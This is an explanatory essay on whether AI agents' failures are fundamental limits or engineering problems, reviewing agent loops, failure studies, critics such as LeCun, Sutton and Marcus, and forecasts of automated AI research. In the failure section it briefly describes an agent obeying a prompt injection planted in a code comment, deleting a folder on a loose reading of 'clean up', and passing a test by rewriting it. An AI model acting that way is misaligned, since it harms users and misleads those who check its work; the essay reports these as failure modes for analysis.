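# Are the obstacles to AI agents fundamental, or engineering problems that will be overcome within years?

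## What a language-model agent is, and four ways an obstacle can be fundamental

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task done. A person can give an agent a task and come back later for the finished work, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question.

Agents sometimes do work that is wrong or incomplete. They lose track of what the user asked for, or invent details. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the design of the neural networks, some blame the way companies train them, and others think engineers haven't finished the software yet. How much work people can hand over to agents, and when, depends on which explanation is right.

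Many published studies of these failures used models that are now at least a year old, and the agents of late 2026 can do much more. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November OpenAI described an automated pipeline that found, validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let a user gain more control of a computer than the system allows. But agents still fail to complete many shorter tasks on their own. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates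 Vary by Task*, 2026). By type of work, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such in-house figures as evidence that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, greatly overstate agents' abilities.

People arguing about progress often cite an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended, as the evaluation group METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

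### How the loop works

The model at the centre of an agent predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural-network design that puts each token through a fixed number of layers of calculation.

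Two stages of training produce such a model. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in enormous quantities of web pages, books and code, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the right token more probable. Nobody has to label the data. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a compression of language, facts and simple procedures into the weights, which loses detail and stays fixed once training ends. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers have used this stage to train models to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

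A model by itself can only emit text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model writes a message and requests no more tools.

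So apart from what training stored in its weights, the model has only the information in that growing text. The text has a maximum length, called the context window, which includes the model's output as well as its input. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the window. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. This is called compaction.

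The harness also has to limit how much computation the loop uses. It can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so prompts that should have matched did not, and the earlier computation could not be reused. An agent's performance depends on a good deal of engineering like this, which is unrelated to the model's intelligence.

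### Where a small task can go wrong

Suppose a shop's software has a function that calculates delivery dates, and an automatic test of it has started to fail. The owner asks an agent to fix it. The model requests a run of the test, and the harness returns the output, which shows that the function should give Monday for an order placed on Friday but gives Saturday. The model requests the file, finds that the function ignores weekends, and writes a correction. The harness runs the test again, it passes, and the model finishes with a short message to the owner after four or five cycles of the loop.

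Most of the known kinds of agent failure could occur in the same job. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks, and grouped more than sixty named kinds of error into six clusters. Their review is a narrative one, and they accept that another team might group the errors differently. Many of their figures come from models that companies have since replaced, so the review is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often each occurs today.

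An agent can go wrong at its first command by calling a function that doesn't exist or passing an argument of the wrong type. When a request leaves out something the tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. In the shop, the agent might guess the name of the test file and run the wrong test.

Now suppose that the courier schedule uses the same function, and that couriers do work on Saturdays. The obvious correction satisfies the test but breaks the schedule. Albayaydh and colleagues class this as a failure of planning and constraint satisfaction, in which agents meet individual requirements but fail to meet them all together. Their starkest example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itineraries with many simultaneous requirements. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced an acceptable full plan in 0.6% of cases. The company's later reasoning model o1-preview reached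 about 10%, and the best system combining a model with external programs for formally checking plans reached about 65%. Although about 35% of plans still failed, the improvement is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on what a system built around a language model can plan.

If the correction fails, the agent tries again, and each attempt adds to the text in the context window. After thirty attempts, most of that text is about failed attempts. In one study of web agents, success rates of 40 to 50% on short versions of a task fell below 10% when the researchers embedded the same task in a long history, even though the relevant information was still inside the window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. Compaction shortens the text by summarizing it, but the summary may leave out the owner's remark that nobody should touch the courier code.

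A developer might instead have one agent write the correction and another review it. The agents may then fail to coordinate, as when the reviewer assumes that the writer has already checked the courier schedule. Across seven popular frameworks for such teams and more than 200 tasks, teams often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop.

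Safety and security problems are a separate group because the agent may cause harm even when it carries out each step correctly. A comment in the code file could contain a planted instruction that the agent obeys (a prompt injection), or the agent could read "clean up the folder" as permission to delete it. In ToolEmu, a simulated environment for high-stakes tools such as banking, even the safest agent failed in potentially severe ways in 23.9% of test cases. Vague instructions often triggered these failures. A more capable model is not necessarily safer in this respect, since much depends on how it handles ambiguity and untrusted text.

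Finally, the agent could make the test pass by changing it to expect Saturday. A benchmark that checks only whether the test passes would record a success. The last cluster, measurement validity, covers misleading scores, which are the fault of the people who build the benchmarks. One re-analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, removed cases where the solution had leaked or the tests were too weak, and a representative agent's score fell from about 12.5% to about 4%.

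Albayaydh and colleagues also identify areas where they find progress credible. Models now choose and fill in single tool calls well. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, compared with about 78% for people. Coding agents have improved on narrow, well-specified repairs, even after correcting for leaked solutions and weak tests. Safety training has made models much less likely to obey planted instructions, though not immune to them. Apart from the safety gains, progress is most secure on short, exactly specified tasks, a description that fits the shop's failing test much better than most office work.

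### Four senses of "fundamental"

Whether any of these failures is fundamental depends on what "fundamental" means, and the field's vocabulary is ambiguous. Albayaydh and colleagues write that planning, coordination and the longest tasks "require qualitatively different architectural solutions", but the architectures they discuss are mostly software around the model, such as separate modules for planning and memory. They also leave open whether the gap between single skills and whole tasks is inherent to language modelling or results from current training objectives. New software around the model, a new neural network and a new training method are very different remedies, and someone could expect one to work but not the others.

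In the strongest sense, a fundamental obstacle is a limit of computation, which applies to every computing system, including people. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. So neither a coding agent nor a human programmer waiting on a frozen test has a general method for finding out whether the test is slow or will never finish. Both can work around this by setting a time limit, which the tool Codex uses to run commands accepts. Experiments can't overturn a proof, but they can show that it doesn't explain a particular failure. If some person or machine reliably does the task with the same information, the agent's failure is not due to a limit of computation. This rules out such limits as the cause of most of the failures in the six clusters, because competent people regularly book trips and repair delivery-date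 functions.

A limit of the architecture applies to all transformers, however large or well trained. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before producing each token. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, no fixed transformer working at ordinary numerical precision can name the correct cup in a single token for lists of every length. The difficulty largely goes away if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because it does a new round of calculation for each token. Such a limit can therefore be narrow, since this one applies only to a single token and an agent can avoid it by writing out the steps. If a failure is due to the architecture, it should persist in every transformer. An ordinary transformer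 that kept succeeding as the problems grew, after more training or with more room to write, would refute that explanation.

Other obstacles may come from the training recipe. They remain under today's methods, and overcoming them takes a new idea, though perhaps not a new architecture. The leading candidate is poor judgment in work that nobody can score quickly. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to get in code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in those fields, and cautioned that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up in the same way. METR has tried one such task, having models design new evaluations of AI and its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff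 considered none of them useful. This is weak evidence on its own, because it covers one kind of task and a small group of judges. The claim of a recipe limit would be in doubt if models trained by the present methods, with more data and computation but no new idea, began to produce evaluations that METR adopted.

The remaining obstacles are engineering problems, which yield to more scale, data, tooling and testing of kinds already known. The forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) calculates the cost of having a model watch video. An hour of footage at 60 frames a second is 216,000 frames. At about 2,000 tokens a frame, that makes 432 million tokens, which cost a little over $2,000 at $5 per million. Cheaper models or an encoding that uses fewer tokens per frame would solve this. The claim that an obstacle is an engineering problem is the hardest kind to refute, because its defenders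 can always say the solution needs another year. Strong evidence against it would be a failure rate that stays the same even though developers spend heavily on the known remedies.

An engineering problem can still take decades to solve. The internet's engineers had a full specification of its new addressing system, IPv6, by 1998. The remaining work was all of a familiar kind, yet twenty-five years later fewer than half of Google's users connected that way. Progress on agents could be similarly slow if they must cope with thousands of companies' odd software and unwritten rules, because new exceptions would keep appearing even if each was easy to fix. An obstacle that needs a new idea can be overcome much faster once somebody has the idea. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was such an idea, and o1-preview, an early product of it, scored about 10% on TravelPlanner within a year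 of GPT-4 scoring under 1%. People who agree on what kind of obstacle agents face can therefore still disagree by decades about how long it will last.

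## The view that the architecture is the barrier

Several prominent researchers think that a language model is the wrong basis for an agent, and that making it larger will not help. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that an agent has to predict what its actions will do. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award for work on reinforcement learning, says it needs goals and has to learn from what happens to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that it needs explicit symbols and rules. Most of their objections are to how companies train and use language models, not to the transformer itself, though people often group the three together as critics of the architecture.

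### LeCun: predicting the results of actions

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has staked $1.03 billion on an alternative to large language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still calling those models a dead end in July.

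His argument starts from how people act. Someone carrying a ladder through a doorway can picture what will happen if they turn left, and doesn't have to break a window to find out. LeCun calls the mechanism behind this a world model. It takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with a world model can compare several actions before it commits to one. A language model can write a sentence about what a command will do, but nothing in its design makes it compare outcomes before it issues the command. (LeCun also argues that small errors compound as the output grows, which is a separate point about long tasks.)

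In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) argues that generative models have to predict every detail of their data, and that token-based ones "simply do not work" when the data are continuous and noisy. This is an objection to the obvious remedy, which is to train a model to predict video the way language models predict text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because their number is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of a video's detail, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is also unpredictable and irrelevant to any plan.

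LeCun's answer is to predict something simpler than the picture. In his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action and predicts the next representation. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper from AMI that LeCun co-wrote, train the two networks together. In simplified form, training makes this quantity small:

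‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR

Here zₜ is the representation of the image at time t, aₜ is the action and F is the predictor, so the first term is the squared error of the prediction. With this term alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving all images the same representation, which would then contain no information about them. The second term, R, weighted by λ, prevents this by penalizing representations that don't spread out. Because the encoder also learns to make prediction easier, it tends to drop details that are impossible to predict.

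To plan, the system needs an image of the goal, which the encoder also turns into a representation. The planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final representation is as close as possible to the goal's. The robot carries out the first action or two, takes a new image and plans again.

A long route takes many small steps, and with each one the prediction gets worse and the number of possible sequences grows. H-JEPA therefore stacks several world models, with each step at one level covering twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the level that moves the joints. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three. The upper levels' representations kept the robot's position but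 not the pose of its legs. A comparison system that divided the route in the same way, but used one kind of representation throughout, succeeded a little more than half as often, so leaving out detail at the upper levels seems to help, as well as dividing the route.

The gain didn't extend to pushing a T-shaped block, where the three-level version did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training data. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned arm movements with recordings of human operators, without having a robot carry out the plans.

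Researchers at Meta have used a similar model to control a real robot arm. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single image of the finished task, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. Larger models generally did better, and in simulation only models trained with around 10²² arithmetic operations or more could push an object towards a target, so LeCun's approach needs scale too. The researchers also found that the prediction error was close to a floor, and they expect that lowering it much further will take more varied recordings, not just larger models.

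These results are about robots. Neither system can repair the shop's delivery-date function, and nobody has shown that an agent built this way would do office work better than a language model. Both predictors are also transformers. LeCun wants to change what the network learns to predict and how the system chooses its actions, so he objects more to the training method and the agent's design than to the architecture in the strict sense.

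Language models may also acquire something like a world model without anyone designing it in. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. But such world models can be inaccurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. One gave valid directions almost every time, but its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. The map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist. Good predictions in familiar conditions are weak evidence that an agent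 will cope when something changes.

Software agents can also find out what an action will do by trying it. A coding agent can test its correction on a copy of the shop's code and discard the copy if the test fails. LeCun's objection is stronger when nobody can undo the action, as with a payment or an email to a customer, or when a trial takes weeks.

His claim about generative models looks less secure than it did. World Labs reports in *Atlas* (2026) that its generative model of that name produces up to a minute of video, keeps it consistent in three dimensions and improves with more training computation. Atlas uses diffusion, a method that turns random noise into an image in stages, so it isn't a counterexample to LeCun's claim about tokens. Nor does producing convincing video show that a model can choose actions well. But if the company's account is right, having to predict every detail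 is less of a handicap than he suggests.

### Sutton: goals and experience

Sutton set out his view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a goal as something about the world outside the system. Predicting the next token doesn't count, he argues, because the prediction doesn't change the world. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so a system has nothing to learn from. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation rather than what will happen if it acts, and a surprising result doesn't change it.

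He contrasts this with how animals learn. A squirrel acts, senses the result, and does more of what works, without being shown the correct action. Sutton wants machines to learn in the same way, throughout their lives, and expects systems that do so to overtake those that start from human text. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which use more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in favour of scaling language models, but Sutton thinks these models may turn out to be another example of the losing approach, because they depend on an enormous amount of human writing.

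The best reply to Sutton is that his description fits pretraining but not the training that follows. A coding model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for passing tests, has a goal outside itself and learns from the outcome of its own actions. When Patel raised reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in the interview, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the empirical world behaves. The distinction is fair but harder to apply to an agent that runs commands on a real computer and reads the error messages.

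The progress of the past two years supports part of Sutton's view. Much of that progress came from letting models learn from outcomes, as he recommends, and o1-preview's gain over GPT-4 on the TravelPlanner benchmark is an early example. But the models that improved had first been trained to imitate text, and this seems to have helped. A network that started with random weights would almost never fix a program by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

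Sutton's other complaint still holds for most agents. An agent will change its next attempt after a test fails, but its weights stay the same after deployment. It can find out on Monday that the couriers work on Saturdays and lose that information by Tuesday unless the harness saved a note. This limit comes from the training method, since a transformer could in principle keep learning if somebody found a way to do it safely and cheaply.

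### Marcus: symbols and rules

Marcus's argument is the oldest of these and the closest to a claim about architecture. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described training a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied every digit correctly except the last. Each output digit had its own weights, so what the network had learned about copying the other digits didn't carry over to the last one. A person shown the same examples would infer the rule "the output is the same as the input", in which "the input" is a variable that can stand for any number.

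Marcus concludes that reliable reasoning needs machinery for variables and rules of this kind, and that neural networks trained on examples only approximate it. They do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. He wants hybrid systems, called neurosymbolic, in which networks handle perception and language while explicit programs handle logic and facts. (Subbarao Kambhampati makes a related proposal for planning, in which external programs check the plans that language models suggest.)

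Transformers avoid the failure in Marcus's example because they apply the same weights at every position in a sequence. Another reply is that coding agents are already hybrids. The language model writes a program, an ordinary computer runs it exactly, and a compiler or tests reject it if it is wrong. Marcus sees this as support for his view, arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that the strongest models of the time owed part of their success to symbolic tools such as code interpreters.

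Marcus is right that exact tools make language models more dependable. On TravelPlanner, systems that paired a model with formal checking programs did far better than models alone. But coding agents don't support his stronger claim that networks cannot reason reliably without symbolic machinery. Most of these agents have no rules of reasoning built into the model, and the network decides which program to write and when to run it. People also use calculators and compilers, and nobody takes that as evidence that people can't reason.

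Testing models without symbolic tools helps separate the two claims. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on formal proof languages and a symbolic geometry engine. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. So the symbolic parts were useful but not necessary, at least for problems of that length. Marcus could answer that a contest measures a system's best performance, not its worst. The worst matters more for an agent that handles a company's payments, and the case for exact checks remains strong there.

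### Gebru and Bender: whether the feats are what they seem

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender question the evidence for progress. *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), the Japanese edition of their September *MIT Technology Review* op-ed *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, reviews the year's announcements. Anthropic had claimed that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed hacking incidents involving their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had announced breakthroughs in mathematics. They argue that outside experts traced the hacking to poor security precautions and found the mathematics less novel than it appeared. In their view, phrases like "rogue model" make a product seem powerful while shifting blame from the company to its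 software.

This draws on an older argument about meaning. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and Bender (2024) argues that language models receive only the forms, so they cannot learn the meanings. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages. When the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no idea what a stick is.

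Their warning about sources is sound, because much of the evidence on agents comes from the companies that sell them. But the feats can still show real ability. Poor protection may make an attack possible, but the agent still has to find the weakness and use it. Mathematics is a better test, since a proof is right or wrong whoever announces it. In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

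The argument from form also applies less well to agents than to the models of 2020, because when a model learns from running programs, the results become part of its training. Bender and her opponents could argue indefinitely about whether this amounts to understanding, but the answer makes little difference to whether the shop's function gives the right date.

### How the predictions have fared

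LeCun and Marcus have made predictions specific enough to check. LeCun made his in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman and at the World Economic Forum in 2025. Marcus made his in *What to Expect When You're Expecting GPT-4* (2022), an open letter to Elon Musk (2022), a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2024) and a list of forecasts for 2025.

| Prediction | Made | Due | By December 2026 |
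|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | No date | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus: nobody will be able to connect GPT-4's output directly to other programs with predictable results | December 2022 | GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Mostly right about GPT-4, out of date for current models |
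| Marcus: agents will get endless hype but stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Largely right |
| Marcus: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus: AI will manage fewer than three of five listed tasks | May 2022 | 2029 | Open |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will use language models as the central component of an AI system | January 2025 | January 2030 | Open, with little sign of it yet |

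Predictions that models would never acquire a particular ability have done worse than predictions that they would stay unreliable. Marcus's forecast about GPT-4 was in effect about agents. Developers connected GPT-4 to tools within months, but the results were far more erratic than those of current models. His forecast for 2025 held up longer. Even in March 2026, by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents failed most research tasks of a few hours when they had no help.

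Marcus's open bets will partly depend on how the judges interpret the word "reliably". Both lists include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions and translating mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form. Agents can already do a good deal of each, so he could lose those points before the deadlines. He is safer on working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which appears only in the letter to Musk, and on writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, which appear only in the bet with Brundage.

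Sutton gave no date in the Patel interview for when systems that learn from experience will overtake language models, and Gebru and Bender judged past announcements in their op-ed, so neither view can be scored as a forecast. LeCun's forecast for 2030 would be hard to score if companies put a language model inside a larger system that plans with a world model, because people could argue for years about which component is central.

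## The view that scale and engineering will remove the obstacles within years

Many forecasters and AI developers expect engineers to overcome the obstacles within a few years. In 2024 they argued that models already had most of the ability an agent needs, and that engineers only had to remove some handicaps. By late 2026 some of them accepted that today's models lack something basic, such as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, but expected AI systems to do the research that would supply it.

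### Removing the handicaps

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) attributed the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to more computation, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that kept models from using abilities they already had. Even an excellent mathematician would do badly on a hard problem if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind. Until about 2022, people mostly used language models this way, and letting a model write out its steps improved its answers without making the model larger.

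His best evidence came from METR's tests of agents. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone and 20% with the further training it had at release. By mid-2024, better training of this kind, tools and harness had raised the figure to nearly 40%. All three results came from the same pretrained model, so an agent's failure in 2023 was poor evidence that its underlying model could never do the task.

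Aschenbrenner listed five limitations that remained in June 2024. Models had no long-term memory, could use only a few tools rather than a whole computer, mostly answered without first working through the problem, worked only in short exchanges, and had almost no information about the user's company. He expected developers to fix these by 2027, turning the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn how it operates like a new employee, and work independently for weeks to complete a project.

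He expected a very large gain from giving models more time to think. Models at the time could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes' thought, while a million tokens is about a month of full-time work. He based his guess about the value of the extra time on a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less training. At a similar rate, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times more pretraining. Hex is a favourable case, though, because a program can work out exactly who wins at the end of any line of play, which nobody can do for a business plan.

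Two of the five handicaps are largely gone, at least in programming. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview three months after the essay, and in autumn 2025 AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* called its successor, o3, at least as big a leap as that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Coding agents are no longer confined to short exchanges. Computer use took longer, and the same review called it the big remaining gap because agents mostly failed at tasks on the open internet. Memory and knowledge of the company still depend on workarounds, such as saved notes and a context window full of internal documents.

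Aschenbrenner thought that giving models time to think might take only a small amount of reinforcement learning, but he wrote in a footnote that it would need "a new kind of training". The obstacle was a limit of the training recipe, and it was overcome within months. His record is therefore better evidence that obstacles can be overcome quickly than that they all need only minor repairs.

### How developers train a failure away

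Developers have a general method for dealing with a failure once they have noticed it. They build a training environment in which the failure lowers the model's reward, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to avoid it.

The method needs a trustworthy score. In the 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that ratings from people moved a model's answers closer to what people wanted but didn't necessarily make it better at hard problems, because people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones. He attributed the previous year's big advance to cleaner signals, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests.

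Suppose agents often make the mistake described earlier, where fixing the shop's delivery dates breaks the courier schedule. A developer could copy the code into an environment, add the owner's request, and write hidden tests for both the delivery dates and the courier schedule. The model attempts the repair many times, scoring 1 if it passes both sets of tests and 0 otherwise. If every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce, so the developer starts with an easier version. With enough environments that pose the same problem in different code, the model should learn to check what else uses a function before changing it.

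Companies now do this on a large scale, and for more than code. The forum post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that builds environments for AI companies. For example, a private equity expert supplies the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria for an environment based on a cross-border leveraged buyout. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

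If what agents learn in these environments carries over to tasks that nobody built one for, most of the known failures are engineering problems. Otherwise, developers could spend decades training agents for one task at a time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) saw the effort put into this training as a bad sign, because a system close to learning as people do wouldn't need to be taught each skill beforehand.

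### Patel's change of mind

Agents can also help build the environments, write the training code and run the experiments, so better agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably a small one first because the largest are so expensive.

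Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The feedback loop is the main reason he changed his mind. His argument has four premises.

The first argument is that progress in mathematics previews progress in other work. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel concedes that models have been much better at proofs and counterexamples than at new theories, but points out that one solved the prize problem anyway. Mathematics may still be a poor guide to other work. One reason, which Jacob Hilton gives in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, is that a formal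 proof is either valid or invalid, so a model can practise with perfectly reliable scoring. But Hilton deliberately left out of his forecast the feedback loop that Patel relies on to get from mathematics to everything else.

The second premise is that AI research consists largely of well-scoped problems, and that solving such problems is even more useful there than in mathematics. A long list of settled conjectures is worth little to mathematicians without new concepts, because they want to understand things, whereas AI companies want methods that work, even if nobody knows why. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Several researchers had used attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 transformer paper, and Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the design two years earlier. A tireless AI system that had read everything might have done so.

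Third, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects automated research to compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this would be about six times the average pace since then. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace, which Patel cites as evidence that the feedback loop has begun. This premise therefore requires much more acceleration than anyone has yet measured.

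The last premise is that systems produced at this speed will be good at everything, including work that nobody can score. This depends heavily on a strong version of the second premise, in which experiments in AI research produce scores that rise only when models become more capable in general. Otherwise, automated researchers will produce better scores without better agents.

After the essay appeared, the AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that people have to define a score before they can improve it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers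 invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, yet both proved useful for much else.

Past progress supports his view, but his measures are further from office work than he acknowledges. Models that predict text better have usually been more capable, but better prediction doesn't show whether an agent will notice the courier schedule. The video game is a better test because it measures how fast a model learns something new, which current agents do badly.

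Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of data. Patel answered with a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, on public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data, both of which require expertise only in machine learning. But the finding is about pretraining, and environments for private equity still start with somebody who knows private equity, although agents could shorten the work by interviewing the expert.

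Another reader, who uses AI every day at work, said he saw nothing like the progress the essay describes. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. His forecast depends on today's agents being good at AI research and on that research then fixing their other weaknesses, so it doesn't require them to be good employees.

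### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the same sequence sooner. In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. He expects remaining limits, such as the amount of data models need to learn anything, to then "melt away" as progress accelerates.

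If he is right, the kind of obstacle agents face matters much less. If the training recipe is the limit, a very large number of automated researchers might need only months to find the new idea required to overcome it, and they might find a better architecture too. Only a limit of computation would be certain to remain.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a good deal. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts in August. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,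 2026) reported that the whole group, including Kokotajlo, thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this technology would rather have only AIs doing its research than the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. The group now puts the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

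The size of this change shows how little evidence supported the earlier forecast. The group estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster. The chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model. Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which reach the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these start from Anthropic's data, including its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

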